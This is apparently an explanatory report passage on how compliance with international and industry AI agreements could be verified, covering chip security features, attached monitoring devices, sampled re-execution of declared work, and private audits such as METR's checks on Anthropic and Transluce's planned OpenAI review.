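*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how states could check compliance at facilities with thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely separate layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If one layer failed, the others could still reveal a breach.

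The owner of a data centre could declare what its chips had done, and inspectors could have trusted machines repeat a random sample of that work instead of all of it. If 5% of the declared work were false, repeating 100 pieces would expose at least one false declaration more than 99% of the time.

Governments can already do some of these checks, such as tracing chip sales, observing large construction projects, visiting declared sites and interviewing staff. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. Together, these methods could support a rough limit on the number of chips in each country, or a temporary shutdown of declared sites.

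Confirming how a country divides its computing power between customers and research is further off. Baker and colleagues found that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology this requires. The monitoring devices would have to reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to let anyone copy a model. Both governments would also have to trust the devices, so neither could simply install its own equipment in the other's data centres.

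### What would show whether private checking is enough

METR's six staff could already check two of Anthropic's promises about pace, the postponed pre-training run and the 14-day wait. They could report whether the company kept both promises, without revealing how its models work, and Anthropic could not veto their findings.

Private checking would probably be enough within the US if every company near the frontier accepted audits on the same terms, the auditors published clear verdicts without asking permission, and any company found in breach fixed it within weeks. The other companies would also have to keep holding back after reading the reports. If they did so even when racing would have benefited them, that would be good evidence that they trusted the auditors.

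State powers would be necessary if a leading developer refused to admit an auditor, ended the arrangement after an adverse report, or redacted the findings so heavily that its rivals could not tell whether it had complied. If a company admitted a breach and carried on, that would also show that the agreement needed penalties as well as information. In China, state involvement is already necessary because only the government can let foreign inspectors in.

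The OpenAI projects will provide some early evidence. Transluce planned to start its six weeks in early December and has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refuses and how those refusals affect Transluce's conclusions.
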